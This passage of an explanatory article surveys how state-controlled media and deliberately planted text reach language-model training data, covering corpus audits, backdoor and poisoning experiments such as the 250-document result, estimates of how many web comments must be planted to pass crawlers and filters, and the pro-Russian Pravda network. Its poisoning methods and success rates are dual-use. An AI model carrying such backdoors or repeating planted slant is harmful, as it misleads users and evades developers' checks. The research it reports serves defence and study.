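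Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all together. Their conclusion is reasonable, though some parts have better support than others. The studies show directly that state-coordinated wording is in a widely used open corpus and that such text can change a model's answers. The evidence that it causes the gap in commercial models is indirect, because nobody has compared a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without the state text.

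The influence so far has probably been indirect and unintended, since the scripts were for Chinese newspaper readers and most of the period they cover came before ChatGPT. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence language models in the past, but says there is every reason to expect it in future. The effect is closer to what the Church Committee called fallout, because the Publicity Department wasn't targeting English speakers who now get a slightly rosier account of the National People's Congress from a chatbot.

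### Newer models

Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by the time the paper appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it tested, as the authors acknowledge in Good Authority. They therefore repeated several of the studies on newer models and put the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* put the 828 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* found the 37-country pattern again. Some of the developers have since released newer models.

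The newer figures are not strictly comparable with the older ones. This time a panel of up to six models judged the answers, and the team left out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the 828 questions in at least one language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, refused 22.5%. If the refused questions were the most sensitive ones, the remaining answers could be misleading.

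The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro also show that comparing a model's answers across languages can understate its bias. Its answers about China were more favourable in Chinese only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable and described China's system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official phrase. When *Cross-Model Audit* compared models with one another in the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times the average. Chinese law applies directly to its developer, so regulation may explain much of this.

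A developer could likewise close the gap between languages without removing the influence, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers it. Chinese and English speakers would then get the same answer, but it could still reflect state text.

### State media from 136 countries

Training data also includes state media from countries other than China. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published an audit of 118 million state media articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. They took outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that classifies them by ownership, funding and editorial control, and searched the open corpora FineWeb and FineWeb2 for pages from those outlets' websites.

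"State media" in this work includes both public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and outlets under government control, such as Russia's RT. The researchers reduced the database's seven categories to two, independent and controlled. US outlets have the most English pages, 15.7 million, followed by those of Russia with 8.3 million, Australia with 6.7 million and Britain with 6.4 million. Singapore, South Africa and Qatar, whose outlets the database classes as controlled, each have more English pages than China.

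State media became rarer in English web text between 2013 and 2025, but the controlled share of it rose from 39% to 93%. Multiplying state media's share of the text by the controlled share gives the proportion of all the text that came from controlled state media.

| Share of English web pages | Mid-2013 | Early 2017 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state media, as a share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.6% | 0.19% |
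| Controlled outlets, as a share of state media | 39% | 64% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, as a share of all pages | about 0.14% | about 0.4% | about 0.18% |
| Independent outlets, as a share of all pages | about 0.22% | about 0.2% | about 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the English web text is only slightly larger than in 2013 and about half what it was in 2017. The larger change is that independent public broadcasters have almost disappeared from the text.

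Li and colleagues identify two causes of the rise in controlled outlets' share of pages. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. In 2024, the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its previous level, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. The researchers attribute this to publishers blocking web crawlers. The controlled share was about two-thirds in early 2023, about 80% for most of 2024 and above 90% from the spring of 2025.

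News publishers have good reason to block crawlers because they depend on income from their articles. Some, including the *New York Times*, are suing AI companies for using their work without payment. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned media have not faced the same financial pressure to charge for their articles. When a publisher restricts access to its work, state media therefore make up a larger share of the news that crawlers can still copy.

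The effect on models is probably smaller than one would expect from the 93% figure. Developers can still train on older crawls, which contain plenty of independent journalism, and can buy articles directly from publishers. The shortage would matter most for events since 2024, which older crawls don't cover.

### The relabelling of American outlets

The 93% figure also depends on how the database classifies American outlets. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America article from 2014 counts as controlled even though the database still classified the outlet as independent in 2024. As a result, 58.3% of American state media pages in English are in the controlled group, compared with none under the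 earlier labels.

With the labels from 2022, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%, so the change in labels does not create the trend. But the exact figures depend on a judgement about each outlet, which can change while the articles stay the same.

### Languages with little text

English has an enormous amount of writing besides state media, but some languages have much less. State outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, compared with 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. The Uyghur figure covers the outlets of every government, not only China's, and the researchers could label only 58.5% of those pages as controlled.

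The Uyghur part of the corpus has 166,000 pages, so state outlets needed only about 30,000 to reach that share. In Chinese, the same share would take more than 110 million pages. A modest news operation can therefore become a major source in a language with little text in the corpus, without any special effort.

A large share of state media in a language's training data does not always mean that a government controls much of that data. The share was 7.7% for Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian), 6.8% for Māori and 6.4% for Scottish Gaelic, and all of this state media came from independent public broadcasters. Publicly funded journalism may be among the best text available in these languages, so removing all state media could make the models worse.

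Waight and colleagues expect institutions to influence models most when they publish a lot, repeat key phrases consistently, and use a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. They tested this on an unrelated subject, the vaccination schedules of more than 59 countries, and found signs that public health bodies can influence models in the same way. In their Llama experiment, the extra text had the most effect on answers in its own language, which suggests why scarcity matters.

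Models can, however, carry some knowledge from one language to another, so a chatbot trained on little Uyghur text about a subject may still draw on what it learned from English or Chinese text. Li and colleagues measured what is in the corpus, not how often this transfer happens.

### What a page count can measure

The two projects identify state text differently. Li and colleagues used web addresses, so they would not count an official article that a machinery company had copied onto its own site. Waight and colleagues matched wording, which finds such copies but also picks up pages that merely use the same stock phrases. This difference is probably part of the reason one project found state media in 0.2% of Chinese pages and the other found state-coordinated wording in 1.64%, although they also used different corpora and definitions.

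Neither method could find a modern equivalent of Britain's secretly supported Background Books, such as a secretly subsidised article by a real author on an ordinary website. Searching by address requires a list of known state outlets, and searching by wording requires a copy of the state's text.

The 0.19% total for English can also mislead because it measures state media against every kind of page, including shops and recipes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it with news pages alone would be more appropriate, but they did not do so. The Chinese results suggest that the choice of comparison could matter a great deal, since the match rate for one political keyword was almost 15 times the overall rate. A chatbot's answer about a little-known party body could depend heavily on official text, even if that text is a tiny part of the corpus.

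One side of a dispute can also supply most of the state media text about it. Russian state outlets have about fifty times as many English pages in the dataset as Ukrainian ones. In a sample of articles about Crimea, which Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014, Russian outlets supplied at least 95% of the factual statements on most topics. They wrote that the peninsula had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. But the dataset leaves out privately owned newspapers, which have also covered Crimea at length in English.

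Even a perfect count would not measure influence. A model might learn from a state article that Crimea belongs to Russia, or only that Russian officials say so, and post-training could change which of these it repeats. Measuring influence requires changing the text and checking whether the answers change, as the Llama experiment did with training text.

### Territorial disputes and retrieval

Li and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on retrieval. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions in English and the claimants' languages.

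In one arrangement, the models received articles only from the state media of the country whose language the question used. For example, a question in Russian would come with Russian articles, and the same question in Ukrainian with Ukrainian ones. This imitates a language in which one government's outlets dominate. In the other arrangement, the models received articles from the combined state media of all the claimants.

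Answers differed most between languages when the articles were in English and came from one country's state media, which uses English to reach foreign audiences. For Llama and Command-R, answers in the language of the country that controlled the territory agreed with a reference answer from Wikipedia more than twice as often as answers in the other claimants' languages. Articles in the countries' own languages caused less divergence. The English articles may be more one-sided, or English text may sway the models more easily, but the experiment could not separate these explanations.

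The pooled articles made answers more consistent across languages but not more accurate by the researchers' measure, which was agreement with reference answers. Agreement was lowest with the pooled articles. Across all the tests with state media, it fell in eight of 16 cases and rose in two. When the models received Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in seven of eight cases, but Wikipedia had a built-in advantage because it also supplied the reference answers.

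## Experiments that plant text in training data

Controlled experiments can measure influence more directly than counting articles can. Researchers train two models identically, except that they add a known amount of text they wrote to one model's training data. If the models' answers then differ consistently, the planted text is the likely cause.

Waight and colleagues added scripted news to Llama 2's training data only at the end of pretraining. Other teams have mixed planted text into the data throughout pretraining. These teams have mostly used small models, because testing each amount of planted text requires another training run.

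### The first experiments

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could insert material of their choice into popular datasets collected from the web. The researchers examined ten such datasets and conservatively estimated that an outsider could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies developers use for training. They knew of no real attack on any dataset of this kind.

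In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) multiplied this 6.5% by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the data behind an early OLMo model and concluded that changes to Wikipedia alone could affect up to 0.27% of the corpus. That estimate is now out of date. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied only 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so the same calculation would give less than 0.003%.

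Zhang and colleagues then tested what planted text does to a model. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them planted. They tried to create three backdoors, each meant to make a model either produce gibberish, repeat confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests whenever its input contained a trigger. They trained a fourth set of models to make planted claims without a trigger, such as that HP printers are better than Epson ones or that California is larger than Texas. Every effect except compliance with harmful requests was still measurable after post-training.

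Of these, the planted beliefs are the closest to slant. Half of the 100 beliefs were about products and half about facts, and the models consistently leaned towards the planted side on questions they had not seen in training. But Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts of planted text only for the gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001% of the tokens, so that lower figure doesn't apply to beliefs.

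### The 250-document result

The best-known number in this field comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main tests, they used about 20 training tokens per weight, because larger models usually learn from larger corpora. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

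Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor's success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' corpus. Earlier researchers had expected the amount of planted text needed to grow with the corpus, which would have made large models harder to affect.

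The same was true of a second backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. The team did not test whether either backdoor would survive post-training.

People often apply the number more broadly than this. PC Gamer, for example, reported that it was much easier than people had thought for bad actors to influence a model's behaviour, without limiting the claim to backdoors. In its own post about the research, Anthropic described the result as one about simple backdoors and cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

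### Why slant needs a different amount of text

A backdoor like this is unusually easy to learn because only the planted documents show what follows the trigger. Adding another hundred billion tokens of ordinary text gives the model no conflicting examples. But a corpus already contains other text about a government, a war or a vaccine. A model that learns from 250 articles praising a government also learns from every other page that mentions it, and a larger corpus usually has more of those pages.

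*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related difficulty in experiments that gave existing models further training on biased text. Earlier training on far more text than the researchers could add had already strongly shaped the models' predictions. For example, Llama 2 predicted the researchers' negative text better than their positive text on every subject they tested. The amount of text needed to slant a model may therefore depend on the direction of the slant as well as the subject.

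The number of planted documents needed to slant a model's output should also depend on how much competing text exists, so a single number is unlikely to apply in every case. Graf and colleagues expect planted text to have more effect in languages with little text online, and Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence in those same languages.

The 250-document figure does not hold for every backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complicated one, in which a model that operates a computer issues an outsider's command when it meets a trigger. They gave their 4-billion-weight model 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the backdoor as working if the model issued the command at least once. When planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, the backdoor worked on 20% of prompts after post-training. With 2,500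 planted documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, it worked on 1.4%.

An amount between those two gave an even lower rate of 0.8%. Each result came from a single training run, so the small percentages are not precise. The results also don't isolate the effect of complexity, because Hu and colleagues measured their backdoor after post-training and Souly and colleagues did not. But they show that a backdoor can remain weak even with many more than 250 documents.

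### The odds of reaching a corpus

In all these experiments, the researchers added the planted text directly to the corpus. An outsider would first have to get it crawled and past the filters. Graf and colleagues used their simulated reader comments to estimate the odds of success.

Their estimate multiplies three proportions:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments (0.034).
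- 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction (0.719).
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters (0.055).

A comment would survive on about 0.13% of the pages tried (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013). Someone would therefore need to try roughly 190,000 pages for 250 comments to survive (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

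Real websites might be harder to use than this suggests. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, only about 23% accepted posts from people without an account, and some of those sites may have protections that a saved copy of the page doesn't show. If only those pages were usable, the number of pages to try would rise to more than 800,000. But most of the 190,000 pages have no comments, and anyone who skipped them would make far fewer attempts. The odds also apply only to the filters for Olmo 3, and another developer's could be stricter or looser.

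The filters did not seem to recognise planted text. They passed 5.5% of the pages with planted text and 7.2% of the pages with ordinary comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data. The comparison is misleading. To affect that many documents, someone would have to try to plant a comment on every page in the crawl. Also, a Wikipedia article is entirely Wikipedia's text, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words on somebody else's page. Such a comment would be 5% of the text on a 750-word page, so planted words would make up less than 0.01% of all the text.

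The comments are also much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment, which is the source of the target of 250. Those documents averaged about 1,680 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words is roughly 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% as much planted text. Nobody has tested whether so little text would be enough, even for a simple backdoor. The figure of 190,000 pages is therefore an estimate of what it would take to get 250 short comments into a corpus, and changing a model may take much more.

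### Advertisements and automatic rewriting

Anyone can pay to advertise on thousands of websites, but Graf and colleagues found that this doesn't work as a way to plant text in a corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on pages in Common Crawl, and 92.9% were empty. These pages contain only an instruction to fetch an advertisement when a visitor opens them, and Common Crawl's software does not carry out such instructions. The remaining slots contained no text advertisements.

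The team then loaded 10,000 of the pages as an ordinary browser would. Most of the slots now filled, but about three-quarters of all slots displayed the advertisement in a separate frame. Browsers isolate such frames from the rest of the page for security, so the advertisement's words were still missing from the page's text. Another 5.6% of slots contained readable text, but all of it was Google's suggested search topics and stray computer code rather than text written by advertisers.

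This result covers only advertisements that outside networks place automatically. The researchers left out sponsored articles, which a publisher accepts and publishes alongside its own. Sponsored articles are much closer to a secretly subsidised book or magazine, and a crawler would copy them like any other article.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text would survive this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents and a trigger attached to harmful questions in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

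The difference arises because a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning. A trigger made of random characters has no meaning and looks like a typing error, so a paraphrase is likely to drop it. A faithful paraphrase will usually keep a clear claim such as "Boeing is more reliable than Airbus". Rewriting may therefore protect a model from crude backdoors but leave in place much of the text that could slant its answers. It could even make a claim look more trustworthy by turning a clumsy comment into encyclopedic prose.

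### Planted preferences before and after post-training

To measure slant, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on corpora that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the chosen company for reasons such as safety or cost. They put 40 of these question-answer pairs in the training data and used the other 20 to test whether the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

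The researchers also trained a clean model of each size. With planted text at 0.1% of the tokens, the model with 1.3 billion weights favoured the planted company 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for the clean one, a shift of 19.0 percentage points. After post-training on example conversations, which contained no planted text, the shift fell to 2.6 points. With a hundredth as much planted text, the shift was 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 after.

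| Model size (weights) | Shift with 0.001% planted, before post-training | Shift with 0.001% planted, after post-training | Shift with 0.1% planted, before post-training | Shift with 0.1% planted, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 points | 1.8 points | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 4.7 points | 3.1 points | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 6.5 points | 4.2 points | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
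| 709 million | 11.1 points | 1.5 points | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 points | 2.3 points | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before post-training, the share of planted text did not reliably predict its effect. At 0.001%, the shift grew with the size of the model, probably because larger models had larger corpora and so more planted text in total. The 1.3-billion-weight model trained on about 52 billion tokens, including about 520,000 planted ones. The 150-million-weight model trained on a similar amount of planted text, about 600,000 tokens, when the share was 0.01%, and its preferences shifted by 16.0 points. The larger model's shift was less than a third smaller than this, though its corpus had nearly nine times as much other text. Slant may therefore depend partly on the absolute amount of planted text, as backdoors do. But a general web corpus probably contains few direct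 comparisons of Citroen with Renault to counteract the planted answers, so this was an easier test than a disputed war or election would be.

Post-training had a larger effect than dilution. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its planted preference, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shifts in those two models were small enough that they could be partly due to chance. In the 709-million-weight model, for example, planted text had less effect at 0.1% than at 0.001%.

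Those results come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the format mattered. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, the preference was nearly as strong after pretraining, but after post-training it had disappeared in the two largest models. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary articles would keep much influence. Waight and colleagues did find an effect from ordinary news articles after post-training, but they had given their model the articles immediately before that stage.

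The experiments don't show why post-training weakens slant. The example conversations may teach a model to give more balanced answers in general. The model may also have learned to favour Boeing only in text that looks like the planted passages, and not in chatbot replies. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) hypothesises that post-training may preserve any behaviour it does not specifically select against. If so, a planted preference would fade when it conflicts with the example answers and could remain when they don't cover the subject. A backdoor would be especially likely to remain, because its trigger would almost never appear in post-training.

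Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that slant can survive post-training. Their models still leaned consistently towards the planted beliefs after two stages of it. They planted 100 beliefs at once, so each had only about a million tokens if the text was divided equally. Graf and colleagues used about 52 million tokens for a single preference in their largest model at the 0.1% rate. The two teams used different models, questions and post-training data, any of which might explain the difference in results. Post-training can clearly weaken planted slant a great deal, but developers could not rely on it to remove the slant completely.

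The test compares the likelihood of two prepared answers, so a shift of 2.6 points does not mean that 2.6% of a chatbot's users would get a different recommendation. A real chatbot might write neither answer. For example, it might list the strengths of both companies but still describe one a little more warmly.

### Medical misinformation

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* on planting medical misinformation in training data. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team worked, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular open corpus, by adding false medical articles written by AI. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

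This 0.001% is a share of all the training data, not just the medical text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers' explanation that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. Vaccines are a small subject in any general corpus, so the false articles, about 2,000 of them, must have been a much larger share of the text about vaccines, and that share is probably more relevant to the result.

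*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8% while scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the increase. The effect is fairly small, and the statistical evidence for it is not overwhelming. Carew, in a summary for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, gives a p-value of 0.038, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. The researchers also tested only one dataset.

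The researchers built a checker that compares a model's medical statements with a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Political slant would be harder to catch this way, because a one-sided answer can consist entirely of true statements.

The medical experiment and three of the others planted broadly similar amounts of text, between about 420,000 and a million tokens each, but their results were very different.

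| What the researchers planted | Planted tokens | Share of the corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | About 420,000 | 0.00016% | Worked reliably before post-training; not tested afterwards |
| An outsider's command after a trigger | About 500,000 | 0.0005% | Worked on 1.4% of prompts after post-training |
| A preference for one company | About 520,000 | 0.001% | Shift of 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 after |
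| False claims about vaccines | 1 million | 0.001% | 4.8% more harmful answers |

The experiments used different models and measures of success, so the table cannot be used to rank these behaviours by difficulty. It does show why a number of documents or tokens means little unless the reader also knows what the researchers were trying to plant and whether they measured it before or after post-training.

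### Planted beliefs in somewhat larger models

Some researchers cut costs by further training an existing model, as Waight and colleagues did. *Layer of Truth* (2025) added false claims to the continued pretraining of models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. The models repeated the claims even when the wording or format of the questions changed. The claims also carried over to other languages, but more weakly. When asked to justify the false answers, the models gave explanations that became repetitive or incoherent as training went on, while the answers stayed the same. The models may therefore have learned the answers without fitting them into a wider set of beliefs. In some of these tests, planted text made up 10% or even all of the added material, so the results are better evidence that such manipulation is possible than that it is likely.

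A warning inside a document may not prevent a model from learning a false claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents labelled as false. The models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked directly, but training on them still changed what the models believed. The labels made a difference only when the claims were outrageous. State articles rarely carry such labels, and most of their claims are not outrageous.

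There is also evidence that text without any trigger can have the opposite effect, a lasting improvement in a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to a pretraining corpus. After identical post-training, this model gave answers that went against its developers' intentions in 9% of tests, compared with 34% for a model trained on the unaltered corpus. In the main experiment, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI also produced a better-behaved model than the unaltered corpus did, but other ways of adding such text made behaviour worse after post-training. It is therefore hard to predict from the planted text alone whether behaviour will improve or worsen.

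### From test models to commercial ones

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, and researchers used it only for a gibberish backdoor. The experiments on beliefs and preferences used models with at most 7 billion weights. The leading commercial models are much larger, learn from far more text and go through much longer post-training. Graf and colleagues' post-training, by comparison, was two passes through a set of example conversations.

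Larger models lost more of a planted preference in post-training in Graf and colleagues' tests, but kept more of a planted backdoor in tests by Hu and colleagues. With the same 0.1% of planted text, one version of the backdoor worked on 2.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion weights, 4.0% with 1.7 billion and 10.5% with 4 billion. Both trends could be real, since post-training gives a model plenty of practice at answering ordinary questions and almost none at responding to an obscure trigger. But both sets of tests used small models, so extending either trend to a commercial model would be a guess.

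Commercial training also has stages that these experiments mostly leave out. Many developers, including the Olmo 3 team, train a model on a smaller, more selective set of text between pretraining and post-training. That stage might dilute planted slant further, or strengthen it if some of the planted text is well written enough to be selected again. Hu and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how this stage affects planted behaviours.

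Developers could test which planted behaviours survive training without waiting for a real attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless behaviours in large pretraining runs, in different amounts, and checking which remain in the finished model. They proposed this for backdoors, but a developer could do the same with a trivial preference, such as for one invented brand of pencil over another. Planting a similar preference about a well-known brand, which other training text already discusses, would show how much competing text weakens the planted preference.

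## The Pravda network and other sites that may be aimed at AI systems

Several research groups suspect that someone is already trying on the open web what these researchers tried in the laboratory. They mainly suspect the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Russian news sites with addresses such as NATO.news-pravda.com and Trump.news-pravda.com. It is separate from the Russian site Pravda.ru.

### What the network publishes

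VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first described the network in February 2024. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had previously worked for a firm that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, an American company that tracks misinformation. The European Union imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025. VIGINUM named the company and its directors, which is good evidence of who runs the sites but does not establish who pays for them. NewsGuard calls the network well funded but does not name a funder.

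The network only republishes other outlets' material. Its software copies articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram, translates them and posts them on many sites at once. In March 2026 its five largest sources were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). DFRLab counted more than 150 sites and more than 80 languages. The EU bans several of these sources, including RT, so the network also gives European readers a way round the ban.

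In February 2026, for example, twenty of the sites reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had told Belgium's prime minister in a call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". They cited an article by Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mainly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concludes that it probably never happened. The posts used a Belgian source for a claim that suited Moscow, much as the Soviet press once attributed the AIDS story to an Indian newspaper.

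News reports often repeat an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, which comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, an American non-profit, counted the articles on ten of the network's 97 sites over 48 hours in early 2025 and projected a yearly rate for the whole network. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. The sample also left out the site aimed at the United States, which published more in 48 hours than the ten sampled sites combined, so the true rate could be much higher. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, another research group, gives a lower figure for 2024 of about 6,000 articles a day, or some 2.2 million over the year. Pulse Z reports that the institute later recorded up to 23,000 a day.

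Many of these articles are copies of one another. For instance, the American Sunlight Project found identical stories on the sites for North Korea and Syria. Deduplication would remove most of the exact copies but not the translations, so the number of languages may affect training data more than the number of sites does.

Few people seem to read the sites. The one aimed at the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. By comparison, RT's main site gets about 14.4 million visitors a month. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. But some of its articles reach people indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, nearly four-fifths of them in Russian or Ukrainian.

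### The evidence on intent

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was most likely aimed at software, and called the practice "LLM grooming", after large language models. Its main evidence was that the sites served human readers badly. They had no search function, the scrolling often failed, and pictures overlapped. Machine translation had turned BRICS, a group of countries that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, into "BRIKS". The operators also did little to attract readers, although other Russian operations have spent heavily on reaching people.

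A cheap automated site would have the same faults whoever it was for. VIGINUM found that the operators had tried to raise the sites' search rankings, as ordinary publishers do to attract human readers. DFRLab adds that the sites list their pages in a form that crawlers can easily follow, but this too is normal for sites that want search traffic. The American Sunlight Project itself offered two other possible motives. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people and other publications come across their stories, or they might hope that readers who see a claim in several places will find it more believable. It thought all three motives could operate together.

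The project also said that the network began in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. But NewsGuard dates it to April 2022, and a footnote in the project's report puts its founding in early 2022. The dates probably differ because there are several related groups of sites, and not everyone counts the same ones. If the earlier date is right, the operators started reposting Russian news before ChatGPT was released and may have targeted AI only later.

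Another possible explanation is financial. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. If a contractor could impress a client with the number of articles published, it would have a reason to produce millions that few people read. This is speculation in TigerWeb's case, but it would explain both the high volume and the low traffic without any plan to influence AI.

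The most direct evidence of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Moscow and makes pro-Russian propaganda there. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan argued that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He later boasted that his websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent" of the world's artificial intelligence, according to an Australian broadcast report that Alena Radina quotes in a University of Technology Sydney article (2025). No known measurement supports this figure.

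Dougan's remarks show that at least one propagandist working in Russia wants to influence AI systems. They are weaker evidence about the Pravda network, because he is known for his own sites, which pose as local newspapers. He also complained that existing models had learned from Western media and called for training "from the Russian perspective", which could have meant building new models. NewsGuard also quotes President Vladimir Putin, who complained in 2023 that Western search engines and AI models ignored Russian culture. But the response Putin then announced was more spending on Russian AI research, not planting text for foreign models.

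DFRLab thinks the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape the answers of certain models. The public evidence better supports a broader aim of getting Russian state news copied by any software that might pass it on, including search engines. The operators may well have language models in mind by now, if only because Western researchers have publicised the idea for two years.

### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

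DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, checked whether propaganda sites had entered Common Crawl. The archive contained 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025. The site itself was growing even faster, and DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had begun to rank it more highly.

Each crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one crawl and a much smaller share of a year's crawls. Researchers have changed models' preferences with similarly small shares of planted text, but all of that text was about one comparison, while the Pravda pages cover a vast range of news stories. Most of the Pravda pages also appeared too late to be in the training data of models such as Olmo 3.

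DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned from such pages. It used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had no post-training. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue with the original text. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the researchers had to test older material instead of Pravda pages.

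A January 2023 article from RT repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. This is good evidence that the text was in Llama's training data, though not that Llama would repeat the claim when asked about the laboratories.

By contrast, the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian operation Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages, but Meta's filters may have removed them. The model may also have learned from the pages without memorizing them, especially if each article appeared only once or twice, so the test does not rule out an influence on the model's answers.

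The Chinese sites in the audit belonged to Glassbridge, which Google's security researchers identified in 2024 as a group of linked public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Common Crawl saved most of their pages without the text, because the pages load it through a script. The operators apparently did not design these pages with AI crawlers in mind.

Press releases on Glassbridge sites did not have this problem. Llama could reproduce almost all of one from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, about its documentary on the Iraq War. But press releases usually appear on many websites, so the model may have learned this one from a copy unrelated to Glassbridge. CGTN had also put its own name on the release, which makes it open publicity rather than covert sponsorship.

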